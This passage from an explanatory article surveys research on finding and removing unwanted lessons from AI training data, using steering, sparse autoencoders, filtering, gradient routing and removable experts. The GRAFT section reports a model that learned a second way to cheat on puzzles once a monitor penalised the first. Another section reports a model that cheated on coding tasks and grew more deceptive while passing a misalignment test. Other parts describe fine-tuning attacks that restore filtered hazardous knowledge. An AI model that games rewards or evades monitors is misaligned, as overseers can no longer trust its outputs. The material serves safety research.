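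When the researchers knew about the stamp and looked at images containing it, heatmaps usually highlighted it. On hand X-rays, the heatmaps' similarity to a perfect heatmap ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But the similarity was still 0.46 to 0.61 for classifiers that did not rely on the stamp, so a highlighted stamp could be a false alarm. No method detected the blur reliably, and heatmaps of images without the cue did not reliably reveal that a classifier depended on it.

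In the same study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. The table gives median ratings for classifiers that relied on a planted cue.

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
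| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people more doubtful, but no group clearly rejected the faulty classifiers without a warning. When people were warned, only the group given concept scores clearly rejected them. These scores measure how sensitive a model is to a concept chosen in advance, so they can't reveal a cue that nobody has thought of. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion and argues, using a different measure, that some explanations may be effective for unknown cues.

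Bad explanations can also do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a study of 1,150 people in which participants who saw uninformative heatmaps became worse at predicting a classifier's decisions. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people practised predicting an AI's decisions with explanations that were 55%, 70%, 85% or 100% correct. Only the group with fully correct explanations did better than chance on average during practice, though this was an exploratory result.

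### What newer evaluations found

Correction with explanations looks more promising once someone knows the cue. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared CFKD and the two forms of concept suppression with group-robust training and with retraining only the last layer on balanced groups. The comparison used small image datasets in which the cue was almost always present. The explanation-based methods generally did better, and CFKD was the most consistent. Delzer and Bender both helped develop CFKD, so a comparison by other researchers would be stronger evidence.

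The study also found that finding the cue is still difficult. Every method except CFKD needs labels showing which images contain the cue, and labelling by hand is often impractical. SpRAy can supply the labels automatically, but it worked poorly when the cue was complex or when images that break the pattern were very rare. Developers also need these rare images to choose settings, so even a good method could end up badly tuned.

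Ordinary retraining on a few corrected examples can make a model worse. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026), a model with a planted cue was 94.4% accurate on clean images and 100% on images with the cue. Ordinary fine-tuning widened the gap, with accuracies of 89.0% and 99.6%. The paper's method, which uses attribution to guide the correction, nearly closed it.

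Some researchers are trying to rely less on people looking at heatmaps. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) notes that most earlier work depends on human inspection, and proposes finding suspicious cues automatically from the relations between concepts inside an image model. *UNMASK* (2026) screens text classifiers using examples that contain a cue but for which the label usually associated with it is wrong. It checks whether the classifier gives that label more often than it does without the cue, then tests the remaining suspected cues by generating altered texts. For the horse classifier, the same check would compare how often it labels pictures of other things "horse" with and without the mark. This requires some marked pictures of other things, and a person or an automatic method must first identify the mark as a possible cue.

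Correcting a classifier also leaves the misleading photographs in the dataset, where later models can learn from them. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) therefore proposes removing the cue from the photographs, which would protect later models and keep the rest of each image. In its watermark experiment, the method selects what to remove based on overlap with an outline of the watermark, so someone must already have found the watermark.

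## Correcting language models through their internal features

Flattery can't be outlined like the watermark in the horse photographs, because it is spread over a whole answer and can take many forms. Researchers therefore look for it in the model's activations, where a single direction can correspond to a behaviour whatever the wording. They use these directions to screen training data, change what a model learns from the data, and correct the finished model.

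### Directions and sparse autoencoders

The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one average activation from another, as in the experiments on harmful compliance and the watermark. Persona vectors, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, use this method. A language model turns a short description of a trait, such as sycophancy, into prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it. The trait direction is the average activation for answers to the first set of prompts minus the average for answers to the second.

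This works only for a trait the developer has thought of. A sparse autoencoder, like the one Rathi and Radford used to label medical tokens, proposes features without any labels. It approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

activation ≈ *f*₁ × *d*₁ + *f*₂ × *d*₂ + …

Each *d* is the direction of one feature, and *f* measures how active that feature is. Training makes the sum as close to the real activation as possible while keeping nearly all the *f* values at zero. Bhalla and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B with about 65,000 features, of which 128 are active at a time. A language model then usually names each feature based on the texts that activate it most.

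In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used an autoencoder with 2.1 million features to study emergent misalignment in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They compared each feature's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning the model on bad advice or insecure code. They then took the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most and added each one separately to the original model's activations. The feature with the strongest control over misalignment, which they call the "toxic persona", responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm.

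A model fine-tuned on bad advice can also behave badly on other subjects. One proposed explanation is that the model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice would then make a bad character more active, because such a character would be likely to give that advice, and the character would behave badly on other subjects too.

### Screening examples along a direction

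To screen data with a trait direction, the developer compares each training answer with the answer the model would have given to the same prompt:

projection difference = (average activation on the training answer − average activation on the model's own answer) · *v*

Here *v* is the trait direction, scaled to length one. Suppose a user shares a poem. The training answer calls it a masterpiece and has a projection of 3.1 on the sycophancy direction, while the model's own answer recommends a cut and has a projection of 1.2. The difference of 1.9 suggests that training on this example would make the model more sycophantic. If the model's own answer also had a projection of 3.1, the difference would be zero, even though the training answer would be just as flattering.

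According to Lambert, this catches examples that filters based on language models miss. But a language-model judge did best in Rosser and Lee's test on risky financial advice.

A document can also activate a feature strongly without causing the behaviour associated with it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated 23 features that can make a model misaligned. The top documents included fan pages about villains, political opinion posts and first-person accounts of abuse. The researchers rewrote some of the highest-ranked documents as question-and-answer pairs, keeping their content and tone, and fine-tuned three models on them. At most 4.6% of a model's answers were misaligned, and the model that reached 4.6% gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

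A language model also wrote new question-and-answer pairs inspired by the same documents. After training on these, Gemma 3 27B gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% after training on pairs inspired by random documents. The subject matter therefore contributed, but only when a model had turned it into an assistant's answers. Vetter and colleagues lacked the resources to test the effect of removing the original documents from pretraining. Without that test, the feature scores are a weak reason to delete people's accounts of abuse.

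Developers can also check features for early signs of misalignment after a trial run. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on datasets of 6,000 examples, varying the share of bad examples. Misaligned answers appeared once about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active with 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero. A developer who saw this could inspect the data before scaling up the run.

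Developers can use the same tools to find useful data. In *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026), Jing, Dai and colleagues selected mathematics problems for reinforcement learning. They calculated how each problem would change a small model's features, kept those with strong effects, and dropped those whose effects resembled a stronger problem's. They sorted the rest by difficulty and by which features they activated. Trained on 43% of the problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached an average accuracy of 52.6%, compared with 49.5% for ordinary training on all of them. It also needed 42% fewer steps to reach the same target. At 7 billion parameters the gain was smaller (61.9% against 60.0%), and the best rival method reached 61.4%.

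This selection does not measure harm, and it could even favour wrong labels. Jing and colleagues deliberately keep every problem that the small model always fails, and a problem with a wrong official answer would look the same as a very hard one.

### What a preference dataset teaches

In June 2026, Bhalla and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to predict what a whole dataset would teach, before training on it. They studied Dolci, the data used for Olmo 3's later training stages, which includes about 260,000 usable preference pairs. Their method has five steps:

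1. Record which features are active in the preferred and rejected answer of each pair.
2. Group features that tend to be active together. This gave 814 groups.
3. Sort the pairs into 512 clusters by the features active in either answer, ignoring which answer was preferred.
4. In each cluster, measure whether the features in a group appear more in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones.
5. Compare this with the rest of the dataset, and keep only differences that have the same sign in two separate halves of the data.

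For one pair and one group of features, the measure in step 4 is:

disparity = (features active only in the preferred answer − features active only in the rejected answer) / features in the group

A feature counts as active if it fires on more than 1% of an answer's tokens. If four of a group's ten features are active only in the preferred answer and one only in the rejected answer, the disparity is 0.3. Step 3 does not use the preferences because clusters built from them would necessarily show a difference. Step 5 removes tendencies of the whole dataset, such as preferred answers being longer.

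The method can also start from the prompts and identify which features the preferred answers gain when a prompt is about a given topic, such as speculative physics. This matters for a behaviour like refusal, which is appropriate for dangerous requests but not for harmless ones.

Bhalla and colleagues checked the predictions by training Llama 3.1 8B on the pairs and measuring which features had changed in its answers. The first version's predictions explained 90% of the variation (*R*² = 0.9), and those from the version that starts with prompts explained 58%. Prediction is harder in the second version because a group of similar prompts often makes up only about 0.1% of the data.

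The most serious unwanted behavior the models learned was complying with unsafe requests. Some preferred answers complied with requests that the rejected answers refused, much as Xiao and Aranguri had found in the preference data for OLMo 2. After training on Dolci's pairs, models refused fewer harmful requests. They also refused fewer harmless ones, which was an improvement.

Training also had narrower effects. The model became more likely to go along with a user's dubious physics, to write fan fiction about questionable subjects, and to recognise which public benchmark a question came from. On sensitive topics, such as problems at work, it added more links to outside resources, almost all of them invented. Most of these examples contain nothing that a toxicity filter is designed to flag.

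### Supplying or removing a direction during training

Once a developer knows the unwanted lesson, deleting the examples is one option. As Dymkiewicz and colleagues point out, this wastes useful training data when the wanted and unwanted traits occur together. Preventative steering keeps the examples and changes the activations during fine-tuning:

new activation = activation + *c* × trait direction

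The number *c* sets the strength of the added direction. Like an inoculation prompt, the direction leaves the model less to learn about the flaw, but it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. After training, the developer stops adding the direction.

Concept ablation fine-tuning does the opposite. It resembles the concept suppression used on image classifiers, but it removes the concept during training, in both the forward and backward passes. It can remove several directions at once, and it sets the activation along each to zero rather than an average. The model then has to fit the examples without using those directions.

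In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on nine tasks in which every flawed example also had a trait worth learning. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting gave the best trade-offs among the existing methods, and concept ablation did worse on average. In three of the tasks, a prompt couldn't reliably produce the unwanted trait before training. Preventative steering worked in two of these, while inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods.

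Their own method replaces the direction with a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter. They train it on the unwanted trait alone, freeze it, and keep it attached while they train a second adapter on the flawed examples. Then they discard the first adapter. In one task, the training answers were in French encoded with a cipher. Models trained this way learned some French without reliably learning the cipher, although the training answers contained no unencoded French. Averaged over all nine tasks, versions of the adapter gave the best trade-offs, but the error ranges were too wide to say by how much. The basic version suppressed the unwanted trait most strongly but also lost more of the wanted one.

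Earlier tests of preventative steering mainly checked that the model kept its general knowledge. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) also tested whether the model still refused harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on examples of sycophancy or hallucination (making things up). Without steering, this raised the trait to between 89% and 100%. The table shows the effect of the strongest steering they tried.

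| Trait and model | Trait with steering | Attack success rate without steering | Attack success rate with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Hallucination, Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Hallucination, Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |
| Sycophancy, Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
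| Sycophancy, Qwen 2.5 14B | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |

Steering against hallucination did little to stop the models from making things up, but it made them refuse far more harmful requests. Tang and colleagues think that the hallucination examples had weakened refusals and that steering mostly counteracted this. The sycophancy direction had smaller and less consistent effects. On the larger Qwen model, the attack success rate in the table didn't change, but compliance with unsafe requests on another benchmark rose from 42% to 59%.

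Scores on general knowledge varied by no more than 2.1 percentage points as the strength changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed these effects. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences are unreliable. The changes of 39 to 85 points for hallucination are much harder to attribute to chance.

### Changing the reward or deleting the data

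Bhalla and colleagues compared steering during training with deletion, inoculation prompts and a fourth method, reward shaping. Reward shaping subtracts a score for the unwanted concept from the reward:

new reward = old reward − λ × concept score

The score can come from a linear probe, a trait direction or a feature in a sparse autoencoder. In direct preference optimisation, the correction changes how strongly each pair updates the model. At the start of training, every pair has a weight of 0.5. If the preferred answer has more emojis and the correction for that pair is 2, the weight falls to 1 − 1 / (1 + e^−2), or about 0.12. If the rejected answer had the extra emojis instead, the weight would rise to about 0.88. The model still learns from both pairs, but gains much less from adding emojis alone.

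They first planted traits in the data by rewriting the answers to 5% of prompts. One trait was a habit of bringing up goblins, and the resulting model mentioned them in half of its answers on a set of standard tests. All four methods reduced the planted traits. For deletion, they removed single tokens, because deleting all of the planted examples would have restored ordinary training. Deleting tokens worked less well for broad traits such as overconfidence, which no small set of words expresses.

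The next test used formatting that Dolci really teaches, such as bold text, emojis and tables. A simple text search can count these, so the results don't depend on a judge model. Bhalla and colleagues measured how far each method undid the effect of preference training:

recovery = (rate after preference training − rate with the method) / (rate after preference training − rate before it)

Deleting tokens and reward shaping recovered the most, usually with little loss of general ability. But nearly every method that targeted one kind of formatting also reduced other kinds. A linear probe for bold text, for instance, behaved more like a probe for formatting in general. The sparse autoencoder's features were more selective but removed less formatting overall. One likely reason is that the autoencoder had split bold text into several features, such as one for each way of writing it in code, so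 using only some of them missed the rest.

Reward shaping had a clearer advantage on refusals. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, it was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Deletion can remove the examples that teach compliance, but it can't teach the model to refuse more than the remaining data do. With reward shaping, the developer can raise λ to strengthen refusals beyond that level. Inoculation prompts didn't consistently improve refusals.

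Steering also caused problems at first. When Bhalla and colleagues applied it to the preferred answers, training weakened the refusal direction itself, apparently because the model adapted to offset the intervention. Adding the refusal direction while the model processed rejected answers worked better. Some of those answers were refusals that the model was trained on this data to avoid.

None of the methods worked well on the narrow lessons. The best one for each behaviour reduced it on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically significant. When Bhalla and colleagues deleted the preference pairs relevant to fan fiction, training still made the behaviour more common. The earlier fine-tuning data contained a much larger group of similar stories, so the model may already have learned the habit, and related preference pairs could have strengthened it. The model also scored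 high on sycophancy before preference training, and stronger reward shaping only brought it back to that level while increasingly harming its other abilities.

### Steering a trained model

A developer who finds the fault after training can steer the finished model, as Li, Chen and colleagues did to reduce toxicity. This uses the same formula as preventative steering, with a negative strength to suppress a feature. Wang and colleagues made the original GPT-4o misaligned by adding the toxic persona, and made the misaligned versions behave better by subtracting it. In both cases they used the strongest steering that kept incoherent answers at or below 10%.

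Vetter and colleagues repeated this on four open models. A single feature made 62% of Gemma 3 27B's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. On Llama and Qwen, the strongest features reached only 25% and 16%. They also fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, then boosted features that this training had suppressed.

| Model | Boosted feature | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
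|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Claims to be an assistant | 22.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Warnings about safety and consent | 20.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Polite uncertainty | 27.5% | 1.3% |

These are large effects, though each test used only eight questions, with 30 answers to each. Models trained on bad security advice were harder to correct. How much a feature changed during fine-tuning didn't predict how well steering with it would work. On Qwen and Gemma 2, the feature that caused the most misalignment when boosted didn't reliably correct it when suppressed. A developer therefore has to test each feature in the direction they plan to use it.

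Steering can also damage the answers. Tang and colleagues subtracted the trait directions from the original models, before any fine-tuning on the traits. Both traits fell below 6%, but the coherence of Llama's answers dropped to 40% with the strongest steering against hallucination. They also cite several studies in which steering aimed at one behaviour weakened a model's refusals.

### Editing a stored fact

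A developer can also try to change the parameters that store a false claim, instead of steering every answer. ROME, an editing method, makes a small change to one layer so that the model completes a sentence such as "Paris is located in" differently. The layer was chosen with a test called causal tracing.

Suppose a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", at a probability of 0.923. The researcher adds random noise to the words "Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. They then restore the original activations at one group of layers and see how much of the probability returns:

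tracing effect = (*p* after restoring − *p* with noise) / (original *p* − *p* with noise)

If the probability rises to 0.47, the effect is about 0.5, so those layers seem to carry much of the information. It would be natural to edit the fact there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, had learned. They replaced each fact with a false one and measured:

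rewrite score = (*p* of the new answer after editing − *p* before) / (1 − *p* before)

At layer 6, ROME's default, edits worked slightly worse for the facts that tracing had located there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers there was almost no relationship. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last.

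So a developer can override a fact by editing a different part of the model from the one that stores it. Hase and colleagues tried several variants of the task, including one designed to match the tracing test as closely as possible. Tracing then predicted slightly which edits would succeed, but always editing an early or middle layer was still a better way to choose where to edit.

The rewrite score covers only the edited sentence. Separate scores measure whether the edit carries over to paraphrases and whether it leaves related facts unchanged, such as the country Marseille is in. Even an edit that did well on both would do little about the accusations in the 1912 pamphlet, because they aren't a single fact about a single subject and a model could repeat them in many forms.

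### Incomplete and misleading features

A sparse autoencoder doesn't capture everything in the activations. The one that Bhalla and colleagues used explained 83% of the variance on Dolci. No feature captures the remaining 17%, and an unwanted behaviour could depend on it.

The names of features can also mislead. The ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment in GPT-4o included "understatement", "first person narrative" and "misc. fiction/narration". Someone scanning the names for signs of danger would skip all three. Wang and colleagues found them only by steering with 1,000 candidates and checking the results. Vetter and colleagues selected features by name, and only 20% of their choices caused misalignment, though this was still far better than random features, which almost never did.

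A single feature may also cover only part of a fault. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't reduce its accuracy, while a sarcasm feature did reduce it. Suppressing the toxic persona feature could leave the model just as likely to give false information.

Simpler tools are often enough for a known behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues cite *AxBench* (2025), in which even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders at steering. Their own best results on refusals and playfulness didn't require an autoencoder to supply the score, since trait directions and probes can also do this. Autoencoders are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. Wang and colleagues report that using autoencoders led them to the relevant directions faster than simpler methods did.

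### Repairing the model with ordinary data

The simplest correction is to train the model further on good examples. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Fine-tuning instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps. This method doesn't require finding a feature or steering the finished model.

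The model repaired by training on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired by training on secure code. Dubiński and colleagues found that models repaired with helpful conversations could pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues from the bad data.

Features may help check such a repair. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues examined a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than before, and other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

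## When deletion or removable parameters are needed

Hiding what a model has learned may be enough for flattery, but not for a working weapons recipe. Lowering the recipe's weight in training doesn't stop a model from memorising it, since 50 copies with a weight of 0.2 each count as much as ten ordinary documents. Tags and secret tokens only hide the recipe, so anyone who has the model's parameters can try to extract it, whereas a model that never trained on the recipe can't recite it.

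### Filtering out weapons information

Chen and colleagues, at Anthropic, trained pairs of models from scratch, one with weapons-related documents and one without. They had no labelled documents for testing their classifiers, so they had a language model write some by answering WMDP questions for the harmful set and ordinary chemistry and biology questions for the harmless set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written definition of harm, classified these documents best, with an F1 score of 0.96. Running it over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they filtered with a much smaller fine-tuned model that scored 0.94.

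They removed every document above a threshold and drew on a larger pool, so that both models in a pair saw the same number of examples. At the threshold they chose, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so they calculate the reduction as:

1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

They also checked harmless chemistry and biology questions, general exam questions, mathematics, prose and code, and found no significant drop at that threshold. The chemistry and biology results matter most because an overly strict filter would damage those subjects first.

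The fall is only 2.9 percentage points, and the unfiltered model was barely better than guessing, so the experiment can't show what the filter would do to a model that knows the subject well. It also suggests that a classifier can test well and still filter poorly. When Chen and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second check, the filtered model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than the unfiltered one. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents on which Claude had scored well.

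### Resistance to later fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues left open whether fine-tuning could restore the missing knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens. For pretraining, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist of biological vocabulary, which was 8.42% of documents. For the last 50 billion tokens, they compared this strict rule with a milder one that kept matching documents if a classifier labelled them harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

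On WMDP biology questions without answer choices, the filtered models performed at chance level, with no apparent loss of ability outside biology. The researchers then fine-tuned them on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning far longer than models with safeguards added after training, which attackers can usually undo within a few hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations when it draws on hazardous knowledge. The same fine-tuning did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

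This matters most for models that anyone can download. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the same study, argues that suppressing knowledge after training is plausibly effective only when people use the model through interfaces the developer monitors. The University of Oxford points out that nobody can withdraw a model once it has been openly released.

However, the filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped against this, so the two defences complement each other, but none of the defences that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. Filtering makes a model a worse source of dangerous knowledge, but it protects much less against someone who already has the papers and wants help understanding them.

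### Legal duties that a flag cannot meet

Developers have to get rid of some data whatever its effect on the model. In the United States and the United Kingdom, among other countries, possessing sexual images of children is a crime, with narrow exceptions, and flagging the images doesn't make it legal to keep them. Staff shouldn't simply erase what they find, because US federal law requires online services to report such images to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and to preserve the reported material for a time.

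Personal data is a more common problem. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have data about them erased on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing or withdrawn consent. Exceptions include freedom of expression, as well as archives and historical research if erasure would seriously impair their work. A flag can record an erasure request but can't fulfil it.

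The duty to erase personal data may extend to a model trained on it, even after the developer erases the file, depending partly on what the model retains. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, advises that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting the data from the model, or obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. Authorities have to judge this case by case. According to the opinion, they can order a developer to erase unlawfully processed data. If that is impossible, they can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided the measure is proportionate.

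A regulator can also order a developer to delete the model itself. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete the facial recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. Removing a block of parameters might not satisfy such an order, because the same training also produced the rest of the model. Developers therefore need records of which data they used to train each model, and legal advice on the exact terms of any order.

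### Gradient routing and selective gradient masking

Where the law doesn't require deletion, it still works only as well as the classifier that selects what to delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hazardous-biology classifier from the *Deep Ignorance* study had a precision of only 44% at 98% recall.

Gradient routing, which some of the same researchers introduced in 2024, keeps flagged text in the training data but controls which parameters it can change. Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking, which reserves a few components in each layer, such as 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons. A text's label determines how it is processed in the forward pass, which produces the model's predictions, and in the backward pass, which computes the gradients.

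| Text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Whole model | Gradients of ordinary parameters set to zero | Reserved only |
| Confidently harmless | Reserved parameters set to zero | Normal | Ordinary only |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | Whole model | Normal | Both |

Switching off the reserved parameters for some harmless text trains the rest of the model to work without them. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved parameters to zero. The 2024 version blocked the gradients of activations instead, which disrupted training more and let more information from flagged text into the ordinary parameters.

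### What happens to missed documents

Shilov and colleagues tested missed labels with children's stories in English and Spanish. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on both languages, tried to remove the Spanish, and deliberately left some of it unlabelled. They then measured:

leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / unlabelled Spanish tokens

With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After removal, its Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from every document the filter misses. Leakage was lower in larger models, but the largest had only 64 million parameters.

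The proposed explanation is absorption. Once the reserved parameters have learned some Spanish from flagged stories, the model relies on them for unlabelled Spanish, so they receive most of the updates from it. Gradients from the trained model fit this. Without masking, Spanish text mainly changed the reserved parameters and English text mainly changed the others.

### Comparison with filtering

For the main comparison, published in December 2025, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, using biology as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. A weak filter removed articles classified as biology, and a strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table expresses lost performance in terms of compute. A figure of 38% means that ordinary training would have produced an equally good model with 38% less compute, and a negative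 figure means the model did better than an ordinarily trained one.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Masking removed the most biology knowledge and preserved more knowledge of related subjects than the strict filter did. It was the only method that made general knowledge worse, with a compute penalty of 5% (the paper also gives 6%). The filtered models improved on general knowledge because the same training budget covered fewer subjects.

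A developer could reasonably prefer the weak filter, which removed nearly as much biology knowledge and did little other damage. Shilov and colleagues accept that filtering might be practical in a case like this, but argue that large models could learn dangerous skills from the few documents that escape a filter. Their models were too small for a meaningful test on WMDP questions, so the comparison uses only loss.

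Fine-tuning the models on biology until they matched an unfiltered model took 92 million tokens each for masking and the strict filter, 85 million for the weak filter, and only 13 million for a model treated with the unlearning method RMU.

Masking can also produce two models from one training run, a full one for approved users and a restricted one for everyone else. But with the strictest masking, the full model learned biology poorly, with a compute penalty of 85%. Letting flagged text change more of the parameters largely solved this and still allowed strong removal afterwards.

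### Several removable modules in one model

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended this idea to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They added separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a less common programming language that stood in for specialised code. The developer can keep or remove each module for a given group of users. This method needs one training run instead of the five needed to produce five filtered models.

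When all the labels were accurate, removing modules worked about as well as filtering. When only half of the training data had labels, removing modules worked better. The modular model then predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering. Roland and colleagues think the 60% figure is high partly because much of a small model's progress on any subject comes from learning general language.

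Their results also support deletion. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones on the removed subjects, while the gap on other subjects stayed small. The modular models followed the same pattern. Roland and colleagues don't know whether instruction tuning or reinforcement learning would weaken the separation, and expect an attacker with enough data could partly restore the knowledge even in filtered models.

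### Removable experts for finished models

Both methods above require training a model from the start. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead try to move hazardous knowledge within a finished model. They use mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. Their method, REX, has four steps:

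1. In each layer, find the eight experts that hazardous text uses most compared with ordinary text. Copy them as new experts and weaken the originals.
2. Continue training. Hazardous text changes only the new experts, and ordinary text only the old ones. The router learns to send hazardous text to the new experts.
3. Remove the new experts.
4. Apply RMU to what remains.

The table shows accuracy on WMDP biology questions. The fine-tuning in the last two rows used 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data that excluded the life sciences.

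| Model | Qwen 3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts removed | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| RMU alone | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| New experts removed, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Same, then fine-tuned without the new experts | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Same, but fine-tuned with the new experts attached, then removed | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

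Removing the experts without RMU left most of the knowledge in place, and RMU alone lowered accuracy much further. The experts mainly made the result last longer. After the same fine-tuning, models treated with RMU alone scored between 71.5% and 81.0%.

The best figures after fine-tuning require the developer to keep the new experts attached so that they absorb what the model relearns. People who download the public model don't have those experts, so the figures for fine-tuning without them are closer to their situation. An attacker who fine-tuned on hazardous text could probably recover more. Jin and colleagues report a loss of less than 3 points on MMLU for Qwen 3.5, but that compares the model with and without the new experts. Compared with the original model, the score fell by 5.2 points, from 82.4% to 77.2%, mostly in biology and health.

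### GRAFT on mixed fine-tuning data

Gradient routing can also confine bad behaviour to removable neurons. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAFT, a method that adds two sets of neurons, one of them removable, to a finished model and leaves the original parameters fixed. Ordinary examples train both sets, while flagged examples train only the removable set, with the gradient doubled. GRAFT also does some training with the removable set switched off, so that the other set learns to work without it.

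For supervised fine-tuning, Ward and colleagues used records of AI agents solving programming tasks. The agents cheated in half of the records, but only a fifth of the cheating records had a flag. After training, the researchers tested Qwen3-32B on 99 new tasks with a prompt that told it to cheat. The GRAFT model never cheated, while models trained without any cheating records cheated on about 30% of tasks, as did the original model. The GRAFT model also solved about as many tasks honestly as the model trained on perfectly filtered data.

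Perfect filtering may have done no better than no training because the model already had the habit. But developers don't always want a model that ignores an explicit instruction. Without the prompt, most methods held cheating below about 5%, and adding the same neurons without routing led to more honest solutions than GRAFT did. Each result comes from a single training run.

GRAFT also helped in reinforcement learning, where a monitor could detect only one way of cheating at number puzzles. Penalising the answers the monitor caught taught an 8-billion-parameter model to cheat in another way on about 26% of puzzles. GRAFT used the monitor only to choose which parameters to update, so evading detection earned the model no extra reward. Removing the extra neurons then reduced cheating of all kinds almost to zero.

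It is less clear why GRAFT works. In exploratory experiments, Ward and colleagues did not find the strong separation between gradients that Shilov and colleagues had reported. They also warn that useful skills can end up in the removable neurons, and that a model that always cheats has no good answers to learn from. In tests by Africa and Holmes, Gemma wrote correct code on 32.3% of exercises after GRAFT, compared with 62.8% to 67.0% after three methods based on inoculation. Developers should therefore measure the skill they want to keep as carefully as the one they want to remove, and do so after the removal.

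### Matching the treatment to the problem

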